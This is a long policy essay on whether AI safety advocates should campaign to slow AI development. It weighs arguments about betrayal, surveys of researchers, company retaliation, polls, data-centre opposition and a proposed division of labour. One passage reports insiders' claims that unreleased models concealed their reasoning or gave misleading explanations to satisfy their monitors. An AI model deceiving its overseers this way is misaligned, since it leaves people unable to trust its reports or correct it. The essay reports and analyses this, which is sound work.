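The second writer also gave a rough calculation. If the odds are only 60 to 40 that slowing AI would be good rather than equally bad, the expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the benefit were certain. General AI research was so much larger than safety research that the same effort would change it far less. On those assumptions, slowing AI wasn't worth the risk of losing researchers' help. But at odds of 90 to 10, the expected benefit is four-fifths of the full amount. The difference in size is a good reason not to try persuading researchers one at a time, but it is a weaker objection to a law, which covers the whole industry at once.

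All these writers conflate the moral claim that campaigning breaks a cooperative bargain with the prediction that researchers will retaliate. Whether a campaign is honourable does not determine whether it will provoke a damaging reaction.

### Whether there is a bargain to break

Grace answers the moral claim by looking at what each side would contribute to the supposed cooperation. Safety advocates would hold back from saying what they want, while capabilities researchers would go ahead and build dangerous AI. She accepts that the difference in power between the two groups might produce this arrangement, but doesn't think it should be called cooperation. She argues that if any available action counts as defection against the world in general, it is building machines that will plausibly destroy it, or standing by while others build them.

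This is a little unfair to Alexander, since the companies did contribute money, jobs and access to models. But they also gained, because safety teams make products more reliable and reassure customers and governments, and they usually didn't ask for silence about regulation in return. OpenAI came closest by pressing departing employees, until May 2024, to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms when they became public.

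Grace would replace "we shouldn't defect" with "we might get punished", which describes the same worry without implying that safety advocates are doing wrong. She thinks the wording can cause harm. There is nothing wrong with seeing friends, but someone who describes every evening with them as "cheating on my partner" will eventually hurt the partner. Similarly, AI researchers may come to feel betrayed if safety advocates keep saying that a campaign would betray them.

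Grace's other argument is that researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think AI might, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. This argument doesn't work for a researcher who sincerely believes the work is safe, and Grace concedes that such people complicate the matter. She replies that when the median researcher sees a 5–10% chance of extinction, no responsible person can be very sure the work is safe. The same reasoning should make an advocate who puts the risk at 90% less confident. But an advocate who lowered that estimate to 10% would still have ample reason to ask for caution.

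Suppose a researcher has considered all this and still puts the risk at 1%. She also expects advanced AI to prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, so six million more people would die if it arrived a year later. A 1% risk to eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost only if it removed at least a thirteenth of the risk, and she may sincerely doubt that it would.

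She then has a serious complaint that people who campaign for a slowdown are wrong and that their mistake will kill people, but this isn't a complaint about betrayal. They owe her an accurate account of the evidence and a chance to answer, and they shouldn't treat her as a villain. They may still speak out, because billions of people who never agreed to the risk would share it. Similarly, an engineer who is sure that a chemical plant is safe can argue with neighbours who want an inspection, but can't accuse them of disloyalty.

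Some ways of slowing AI would be betrayals, such as an evaluator publishing a company's methods after promising to keep them confidential, or a researcher taking a job in order to obstruct the work from inside. One of the forum writers assumed that anyone trying to slow AI research would do so secretly, and Alexander imagined advocates turning on the companies "when they least expect". Open campaigning doesn't involve this kind of deceit, so Grace has the stronger argument on the moral claim.

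### What surveys of AI researchers show

Grace's belief that many researchers share the concern relies largely on surveys she ran herself. She led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey goes to people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median of 5–10% she cited in her 2022 essay came from that year's survey, which had 738 respondents.

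In 2023, AI researchers answered a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

The newest results, announced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, date from December 2024 but were not published until September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 people answered the extinction question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median doubled from 5%, but opinion changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can double the median, and the mean rose by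 less than two points.

The answers also vary widely. A chart of the same results in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* shows a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. Hanania takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. A commenter pointed out that some of the low estimates may assume governments will step in, in which case they are not an argument against regulation.

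About a tenth of the researchers contacted for the 2024 survey replied, down from 15% the year before. About half of those who answered the extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who ignored the survey thought the risk was lower than that, the true share in the field would be about 5%. That assumption is extreme, especially since participants in the 2023 survey were paid and were told little about its contents in advance. Still, the surveys are much better evidence that a sizable minority of researchers is worried than that a majority is.

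Researchers can also worry about AI without wanting a slowdown. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so a fear of losing a race can't explain why most didn't choose a slower rate.

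This is a problem for Grace, who infers rather quickly from researchers' fear of AI that they want caution. Many seem to expect great benefits and accept the danger that comes with them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that, of the 68% who thought in 2023 that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. Most researchers did agree that safety research should have a higher priority, but that would require very little of capabilities researchers.

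Opinion may have moved since then, though the evidence is thin. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after a summer of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly four in ten wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, which would mean that at least a tenth wanted a stop. Nearly half of respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of almost ten points.

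Alexander had also worried about losing students and academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 prominent researchers from universities and the leading companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is small, and Krueger runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. If that difference holds more widely, though, a campaign for a slowdown might meet more resistance from academics than from company researchers.

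### What staff at the companies have asked for

Company employees have since made the request themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced AI if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026). WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reports that the signatories included vice presidents at Meta and Google.

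The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, and signing it carried little personal risk because a thousand colleagues and some senior managers signed too. The companies employ many times more people than signed. Still, the letter undermines Byrnes's prediction that researchers would regard anyone who made such a request as a Luddite, since some of the signatories were researchers.

Some researchers went further in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that he had worked on pre-training at both companies, which makes him a capabilities researcher. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could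 kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), based on conversations with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, describes colleagues agreeing with Coxon rather than treating Coxon as a traitor. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. Another was glad that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Six of the employees told the newspaper that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Workers had also formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to press for such safeguards.

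By late November, the disagreement inside the companies had sharpened. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises what more than two dozen people told Axios. They reported that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and some insiders wanted new training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a dispute between worried workers and managers who want to keep their companies' place in the race.

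People who are content with the pace of research have little reason to sign a letter or call a reporter, so none of this shows how common the worry is. Neither do the interviews filmed by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon. SMARTmania reports that Palisade recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them. Palisade admits that it found the participants through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Still, current Google DeepMind employees agreed to appear on camera for a group that warns the public about their employer's product, which would be surprising if researchers regarded such groups as enemies.

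### Who has retaliated

The case for campaigning depends heavily on how likely retaliation is. Suppose a campaign could delay dangerous AI by a year, and that angry companies would respond by cutting useful safety research by 30% for the three years before dangerous AI was due. If they were certain to respond in this way, safety research would lose 10.8 months of progress. A year's delay would then add only 8.4 months, because research would be running at 70% of its usual rate, and even a successful campaign would do more harm than good. If the chance of retaliation were 10%, the expected loss would be about 1.1 months, and the campaign would be worth trying with as little as a 9% chance of success. (This counts only safety research. Lawmakers and negotiators would also use the extra year.)

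An early test came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No laboratory stopped, but the companies didn't break with the safety community either. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in July OpenAI announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence. The institute had no special access to lose, so its experience is weaker evidence of what would happen to a group that did.

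The nearest thing to the revolt that the forum writers feared happened that November. OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to the AI safety community, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. The board had accused him of not being consistently candid with it, and had not asked for a slowdown. The employees also stood to lose a share sale that would have made many of them rich. The episode shows how quickly AI staff can unite when they think someone is about to wreck their company, but not how they would treat people who asked for a law that applied to every company.

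A better test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and face legal action if they failed to. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did some eminent researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, but they made public arguments about the bill, which is ordinary disagreement. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading companies signed a statement supporting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

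OpenAI's managers were much more aggressive in 2025. The company was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, and used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small AI policy group. OpenAI wanted, among other things, documents about SB 53, a California safety bill that Encode had supported. The company said it was trying to find out whether Musk was funding its critics. That was a legitimate question for the lawsuit, but answering it hardly required Encode's papers about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", even though he said that speaking up might risk his career.

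Investors have mostly used money to influence AI policy. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Fifteen months later, Brockman signed OpenAI's statement that people must remain in control of the future. By then, Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

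Executives and investors, then, have done most of the retaliating, and researchers have sometimes objected to it, as Achiam did. This makes the prediction less worrying for recruitment, since the people safety researchers hope to hire are not the ones sending subpoenas. Small campaign groups have more reason to worry, because a company can impose heavy legal costs on them whatever its researchers think.

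Advocates who asked for less than a slowdown still met opposition. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the law that Bores sponsored is similar. Companies and investors fought these measures to defend their freedom from regulation. Advocates who keep quiet about a slowdown to avoid a fight may therefore face one anyway, over a much weaker measure.

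### What closeness to the companies costs

Safety advocates also give something up to stay on good terms with AI companies, but the loss is harder to see because it consists largely of things nobody says. Grace suspects that the fear of seeming uncooperative helped make slowing AI a nearly taboo subject among people who worked on AI risk. If she is right, this fear discouraged them from discussing a slowdown without any company having to threaten them.

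Money and careers strengthen the effect. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head joined OpenAI's board. Such a funder may be able to influence a company from the inside, but would find it awkward to pay for a campaign against what the company does. Individuals face the same difficulty. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, told viewers they should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

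Companies can also withdraw what they give in return without any quarrel. When OpenAI set up its team for aligning superintelligence in 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, although the institute had not campaigned against it. Hassabis has not done the favour Alexander hoped for, since Google kept up its pace in the autumn when Hassabis endorsed pacing.

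Being close to the AI companies has advantages, however. Much of what outsiders know about the dangerous behaviour of unreleased models comes from people with access to them, and people take a warning from Hubinger more seriously because he works at Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Grace doubts that it helps to have caring people in the room. If the usual argument about AI is right, a superhuman system will pursue its own aims however the people who switch it on feel. But she adds that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

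Access does damage when it makes people understate what they believe. Advocates could keep more of both their access and their candour by accepting limits on what information they share, but not on what opinions they express. An evaluator can promise not to reveal how a company trains its models while remaining free to say that the company should stop. If a company refuses those terms, the public can take that into account when reading the evaluator's reports. Harsher critics may even make blunt insiders more welcome. This would be a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals increase support for its moderates.

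Geoffrey Irving is one blunt insider. He worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, which needs the companies' cooperation to test their models. He puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, Irving told Reuters that this was not enough, because companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination when, in his view, they could simply stop.

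## Who else could do slowdown work

AI researchers might feel betrayed if the AI safety community campaigned for a slowdown, but they could hardly say the same of a trade union or a farming town, which never had an alliance with them. Grace made this point while complaining more broadly about the word "we". People told her that "we" couldn't slow down because the other side would win, and that "we" couldn't ask for regulation because it would spoil "our" relations with AI companies. She asked who "we" were, and why anyone was planning only for that group.

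### Who "we" are

"We" means the United States in the first of those objections and the AI safety community in the second. The United States has a lead to lose, but its government doesn't depend on the friendship of AI researchers, while the safety community has those friendships but no lead. Using one word for both makes it easy to imagine a single actor who faces both obstacles.

| Who "we" are | Why "we" supposedly can't slow AI | Who may not face that obstacle |
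|---|---|---|
| The speaker, perhaps with some readers | They are too few to matter | Organisations with members, money or legal powers |
| The AI safety community | It would lose its friends in the companies | Groups that never had such friends |
| The United States | China would take the lead | China, which could propose a mutual limit |

Amodei's plan for pacing gives separate tasks to Anthropic, AI companies in democratic countries, and governments.

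Some reasons for not working to slow AI apply only to the person giving them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, is sceptical of efforts to slow AI, partly because he has limited time and thinks he should spend it on alignment. He added that this reason was specific to him, so it isn't a reason for a bishop or a state senator to avoid such work.

### Advising Estonia and advising China

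Grace argues that if anyone in the world has a good strategy and you can talk, "then there is probably a strategy for you". Her argument needs four premises:

- Someone has a good option.
- You can reach them.
- They can be moved.
- Your approach doesn't backfire.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 41%, so "probably" is too strong. But writing a few letters can still be worthwhile for a small chance of persuading someone important. The principle is more useful as advice to search more widely than as a prediction of success.

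Grace mentions Estonia as a place where an American might be heard. She accepts that the US government is more likely than Estonia's to listen to Americans, but "not infinitely much" more likely. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and no leading AI developer. Its best option is probably to argue for stricter AI rules in the Council of the EU, where it has one of 27 votes. Its leaders are fairly easy to reach, since Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, could make introductions. But because of him, they have probably heard the arguments already. They still want more AI in the country, and in 2025 Estonia began giving secondary-school pupils AI tools in partnership with OpenAI. They also rely on American protection against Russia, so they would be reluctant to defy Washington. There is little risk in an American trying to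 advise them, but it probably wouldn't achieve much.

China has a much better option, since it could offer the United States a mutual limit, but the other three premises are doubtful. Few Americans can reach anyone who influences AI policy in Beijing. Chinese leaders also have reasons not to be persuaded. The Brussels Times points out that China can connect new data centres to its grid without the political fights that American developers face, and that a slowdown by American companies would help Chinese ones sell their models in developing countries.

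Urging China to slow down also risks backfiring. Amodei paired pacing with tighter chip controls, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal a Cold War playbook. An American who simply advises China to slow down will sound much the same. It would be safer for an American to suggest that China propose a verified limit on both countries, and to call publicly for the same limit at home.

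In these two cases, the government that is easier to reach has less power over AI. People who want to slow AI may therefore have the most effect by approaching someone they already know who has some power, such as a state legislator or a pension fund trustee.

Grace also guessed, admittedly without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. This was partly tested in September 2026, when four heads of leading AI companies endorsed pacing. By December, the result was a few pauses lasting weeks. The leaders may not have been fully convinced, or four may have been too few. Either way, their agreement was not enough, which makes pressure from outside the industry more important.

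### What the public wants

Byrnes had expected voters to reject a campaign for regulation, but Grace thought ordinary people were easier to get worried about AI than intellectuals were. She had discussed AI risk with taxi drivers and her therapist without much trouble, and a make-up artist once ranted to her about it at length.

Recent polls support Grace. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". The pollster's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

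Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. A second poll, of 2,051 adults in the same month, came closer to measuring support for government action. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people wanted to slow AI, though very few wanted to stop it altogether, and that more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does.

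People who want both slower American AI and a lead over China might favour limiting both countries, accept a smaller lead, or not have noticed the tension. The most useful poll question would be whether they would still support a slowdown if China refused to join, but both polls covered China separately. In the first, slightly less than half of adults thought competing with China was highly important. If the figure was 45%, between 19% and 55% of adults could think AI is moving too fast without considering that competition highly important. Supporters of a unilateral slowdown could therefore be a majority or a small minority.

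In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. However, the question did not mention China or any particular rule.

### Residents who oppose data centres

Residents have done more to obstruct AI than any other group outside the industry, mostly for reasons unrelated to human extinction. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida and found that they almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Residents also complain of pollution, noise and water use, and many want a say in what gets built near them. They can slow construction of the data centres that house AI chips.

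On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). It also shows that many of the winning measures were narrower than the bans or halts Mother Jones describes. Some apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. A Kansas measure was among the strictest. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that it imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless the public votes to reverse it.

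The most widely repeated figure about this opposition, from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), is that it blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in early 2026. Two later counts help put that figure in proportion. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives figures from Relae, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

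| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Projects cancelled after local opposition | 16, worth about $64 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | Autumn 2026 | Projects that moratoriums will probably delay | 3, with a capacity of 2.3 gigawatts |

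Data Center Watch did publish the figure of 75, but its public summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and the firm sells the details. A project delayed by a month therefore counts the same as one that was cancelled. If cancellations were as common in that quarter as Relae found them two quarters later, they would make up about a fifth of the 75. The opposition did grow quickly. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $156 billion, and Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in three months.

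It is also hard to know how many of these projects would have gone ahead on time without the protests. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections among the other causes of delay.

SemiAnalysis expected American data centres with a capacity of 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, more than double the figure for 2026, and its forecast had barely changed in a year. Most moratoriums only stop officials from accepting new applications, so they don't affect projects that already have permits. Michigan's 45 moratoriums held up almost nothing. The 2.3 gigawatts are about 6% of the forecast. By the earlier rule that each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, losing 6% would set developers back by about nine days.

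The audit covered only moratoriums, so it leaves out projects that councils rejected or developers abandoned. It also leaves out Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott paused around 1,800 projects in 2026 while officials studied their effects on water and the power grid. That pause may end in December. But Abbott lost his seat in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Future restrictions may also affect more projects, because Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that governments are increasingly acting before developers propose anything. Still, opponents would have to halve AI developers' computing power to delay AI by about three months.

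Residents may also stop objecting long before that. A developer that pays for its own power plant, uses less water and shares its tax payments with the town has met most of their demands, but the AI in its data center would be just as dangerous.

### Legislators and courts

Legislators mostly want to satisfy the people who elect them, and they can bind every company in their jurisdiction. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote preserved the states' power to slow AI, though it did not slow AI by itself. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

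The midterm elections strengthened the incentive. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", although it is hard to tell from one race how much that mattered. Mother Jones reports that Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates friendly to AI, and Republicans still lost control of Congress. McLaren notes that some leading House Democrats now want a national moratorium on new data centres. One of them is Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that decides how bills reach the House floor. Trump could veto such a bill, and both chambers would need a two-thirds majority to override him.

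Courts decide only the cases that others bring. They can order a company to stop something or make it pay so much that it changes its behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had trained its models on pirated books. The same year, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Such cases may make companies more careful about data and products, but Anthropic's settlement did not stop it from training larger models.

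Courts can also prevent a slowdown. TechRadar reports that Hill County in Texas imposed a one-year ban on new data centres in its rural areas, then withdrew it after a developer sued. The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* want a court to punish companies for agreeing to slow down. Judges also usually act only after someone has been harmed.

### Unions and churches

Unions want to protect their members' jobs and pay, and they can slow the use of AI at work through strikes and contracts. In 2025, American video game performers ended a strike of nearly a year after winning rules on when companies could make digital copies of them. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that forbids fully automated terminals. Neither agreement restrains an AI laboratory directly. Only if many unions won similar terms would slower adoption reduce AI companies' income, and therefore what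 they could spend on research.

Unions also disagree with each other. Construction unions have supported data centres because their members build them. The American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to train teachers to use AI. A strike by AI developers' employees would slow AI most directly.

Churches can influence what their members consider acceptable, though they have no power over AI companies. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers' rights during the first industrial revolution and AI was bringing a new one. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Paolo Benanti,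 a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader close to Trump.

No developer stopped work in response. But religious objections may matter more to job-seekers and politicians than to company boards, and they could reach conservatives who distrust environmental groups or unions. In Grace's account, stigma works this way, by slightly changing thousands of small decisions without anyone having to win a large one.

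### Investors and scientists in other fields

Investors want a return, and they could slow AI by refusing to fund chips and data centres. They have become a little more cautious. The Brussels Times reports that the largest data-centre companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026, and that lenders charged AI-related borrowers about 0.37 percentage points more than comparable companies. On $350 billion, that is about $1.3 billion a year in extra interest, which is too little to change the companies' plans.

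A sudden loss of investor confidence could do much more to slow AI. Almost half of the American data centres in development belong to first-time developers, according to The Week, and lenders could easily abandon them. That would slow construction, but not for safety reasons, and the money would probably return as soon as profits did. Shareholders who did care about safety would struggle to force changes at some of the largest companies, since Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta and Google's two founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, its parent company.

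Scientists in other fields have narrower but more precise influence, because AI companies need their data and expertise. The researchers who built Evo 2, a model released in February 2025 that analyzes and generates DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make it less useful for designing dangerous viruses. If biologists kept their most hazardous data private, they could slow one dangerous capability without affecting the rest of AI, although a determined developer might produce the data itself.

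Scientists can also lend their authority to political demands. In September 2025, ten Nobel laureates joined more than 200 other public figures and experts in asking governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, governments have not done so.

### When a slowdown is badly aimed

Grace doesn't think it matters much whether these groups understand how AI works, because it is easier to break something than to make it run well. Regulators who know little about an industry slow it down all the time without meaning to, and public dislike has slowed genetic engineering. She expects even badly aimed efforts to slow things "in the vicinity of AI progress" to slow AI on balance.

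Shah's main objection is that a slowdown could mostly affect the companies with safety teams. He imagines public pressure leading to a law that limits computing power for companies that say they are building human-level AI, as most companies with safety teams do. Others may be building equally powerful systems but escape the law because they dismiss the idea of human-level AI and call their products tools.

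Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one, and a law delays only the careful company, by nine months. Grace is right that the law slows things down, since the first dangerous AI arrives six months later, but the careless company now builds it. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% with the careful company and 30% with the careless one, the law does harm unless the extra six months reduce the careless company's risk by more than ten percentage points. A law that delayed both companies by nine months would gain more time and keep the careful one ahead.

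Lawmakers can avoid the loophole Shah describes by ignoring what companies call their products. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever its purpose. But choosing such a threshold, and changing it as methods improve, requires the kind of expertise that Grace thinks obstruction doesn't require. Her claim is convincing when the goal is to slow AI as a whole, but much less so when the goal is to slow every developer evenly.

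The fight over data centres shows that a blunt measure can affect companies unevenly, though not quite in the way Shah feared. Local bans rarely depend on whether a company has a safety team, but they favour companies that already have land, permits and power. National Law Review reports that existing sites are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build, which protects the leading companies whether or not they are careful. Companies can also look for sites that the bans don't cover. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google campus in Michigan escaped the moratoriums because its land was already zoned for data processing, and that SpaceX's planned site in Brownsville, Texas, is on land that the city had removed from its limits.

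A rule that restricted only public grid connections would be closer to Shah's case, because it would favour whoever was most willing to burn gas on site. One of the SemiAnalysis researchers said the firm would worry about a strict state moratorium that also blocked projects with their own power supply.

Even if residents won a data-centre limit that applied equally to every company, it might do little to slow the most dangerous work, which is training new models. Companies use much of their computing power to answer customers' questions. If they ran short, they could raise prices or ration customers' use and keep training at nearly the same pace.

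## What a division of labour would require

A law that slows the training of dangerous models has to describe that training accurately, and most of the people who could do so work for AI companies or depend on them for access. People outside the companies can campaign for such a law without risking their jobs, but they know less about what it should cover. This suggests dividing the work, so that some people keep working with the companies on safety research, testing and standards, while others, who need nothing from the companies, press for a slowdown. The AI safety community would then not have to make Alexander's choice between keeping an alliance and betraying it.

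Alexander has since moved towards this view. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* recommended that readers who wanted to help should join PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. The same post advertised large grants for technical safety research.

A division of labour can also become an excuse. Employees who think a slowdown is necessary may leave it to campaigners to ask for one, and there may be too few campaigners for anyone to notice.

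### Eleven tasks

Grace lists eleven forms that slowing AI could take and notes that the best person for the job differs between them, but she doesn't say who would suit each. The table lists suggested requirements for each task. "Independence" here means not relying on an AI company for money, work or permission.

| Task | Skills | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop advancing AI oneself | None | A job or investment to give up | Enough savings to leave |
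| Persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to stop | Technical credibility | Personal contacts | Useful |
| Get them to stop without persuading them, by bargaining, payment or public criticism | Negotiation, campaigning | Money or publicity | Essential |
| Warn the public | Writing, broadcasting, building demonstrations | Media, working models | Essential |
| Organise researchers who fear their own work | Organising | The trust of company staff | From managers |
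| Move money and people to safer research | Judging research | Funders, heads of laboratories | Useful |
| Write precautions for specific situations | Detailed technical knowledge | Unreleased models, training plans | Needed for checking, less for drafting |
| Reduce the computing power available | Law, trade, hardware | Governments, chip makers | Essential |
| Adopt policies at one company that slow others | Management | A senior post there | None |
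| Change how scientists publish | Editing, peer review | Journals, conferences | Useful |
| Help other people do any of these | Explaining, introducing people | Varies | Varies |

Only insiders can organise a company's staff from within or keep its useful discoveries from rivals. Outsiders are better suited to criticising companies and working to limit computing power, because a company can silence critics it pays and has strong reasons to want more chips.

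Both groups are needed to write precautions. Leicht and Singer point out that companies would first have to agree on what counts as paced development. They could define it by what models can do, or by how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and building new systems. To judge those options, campaigners need to know how companies use their chips. Campaigners are still needed because a company can't be trusted to choose the option that restricts it most. Grace's model for this task is the work of geneticists in the 1970s. In 1974, they called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, at Asilomar in California, they agreed on guidelines that let most of the work resume and ruled out certain experiments. Those scientists were restricting their own work, and they had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

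Some of the tasks conflict. A company that publishes less gives its followers less to copy, but it also tells campaigners and legislators less.

### Telling the groups apart

If companies and politicians can't distinguish campaigners from safety researchers, they may blame the researchers for what the campaigners do. The campaign groups are hard enough to distinguish from each other:

| Group | What it wants | How it presses for it |
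|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause in developing the most advanced AI | Lawful protests, leaflets, lobbying |
| ControlAI | A ban on developing superintelligence | Appeals to legislators and the public |
| MIRI | An international halt to developing superintelligence | A draft treaty, briefings for politicians |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters, policy work |
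| Stop AI | An end to the development of superintelligence | Civil disobedience |
| Pull the Plug | Binding decisions on AI by citizens' assemblies | Marches, disrupting industry events |

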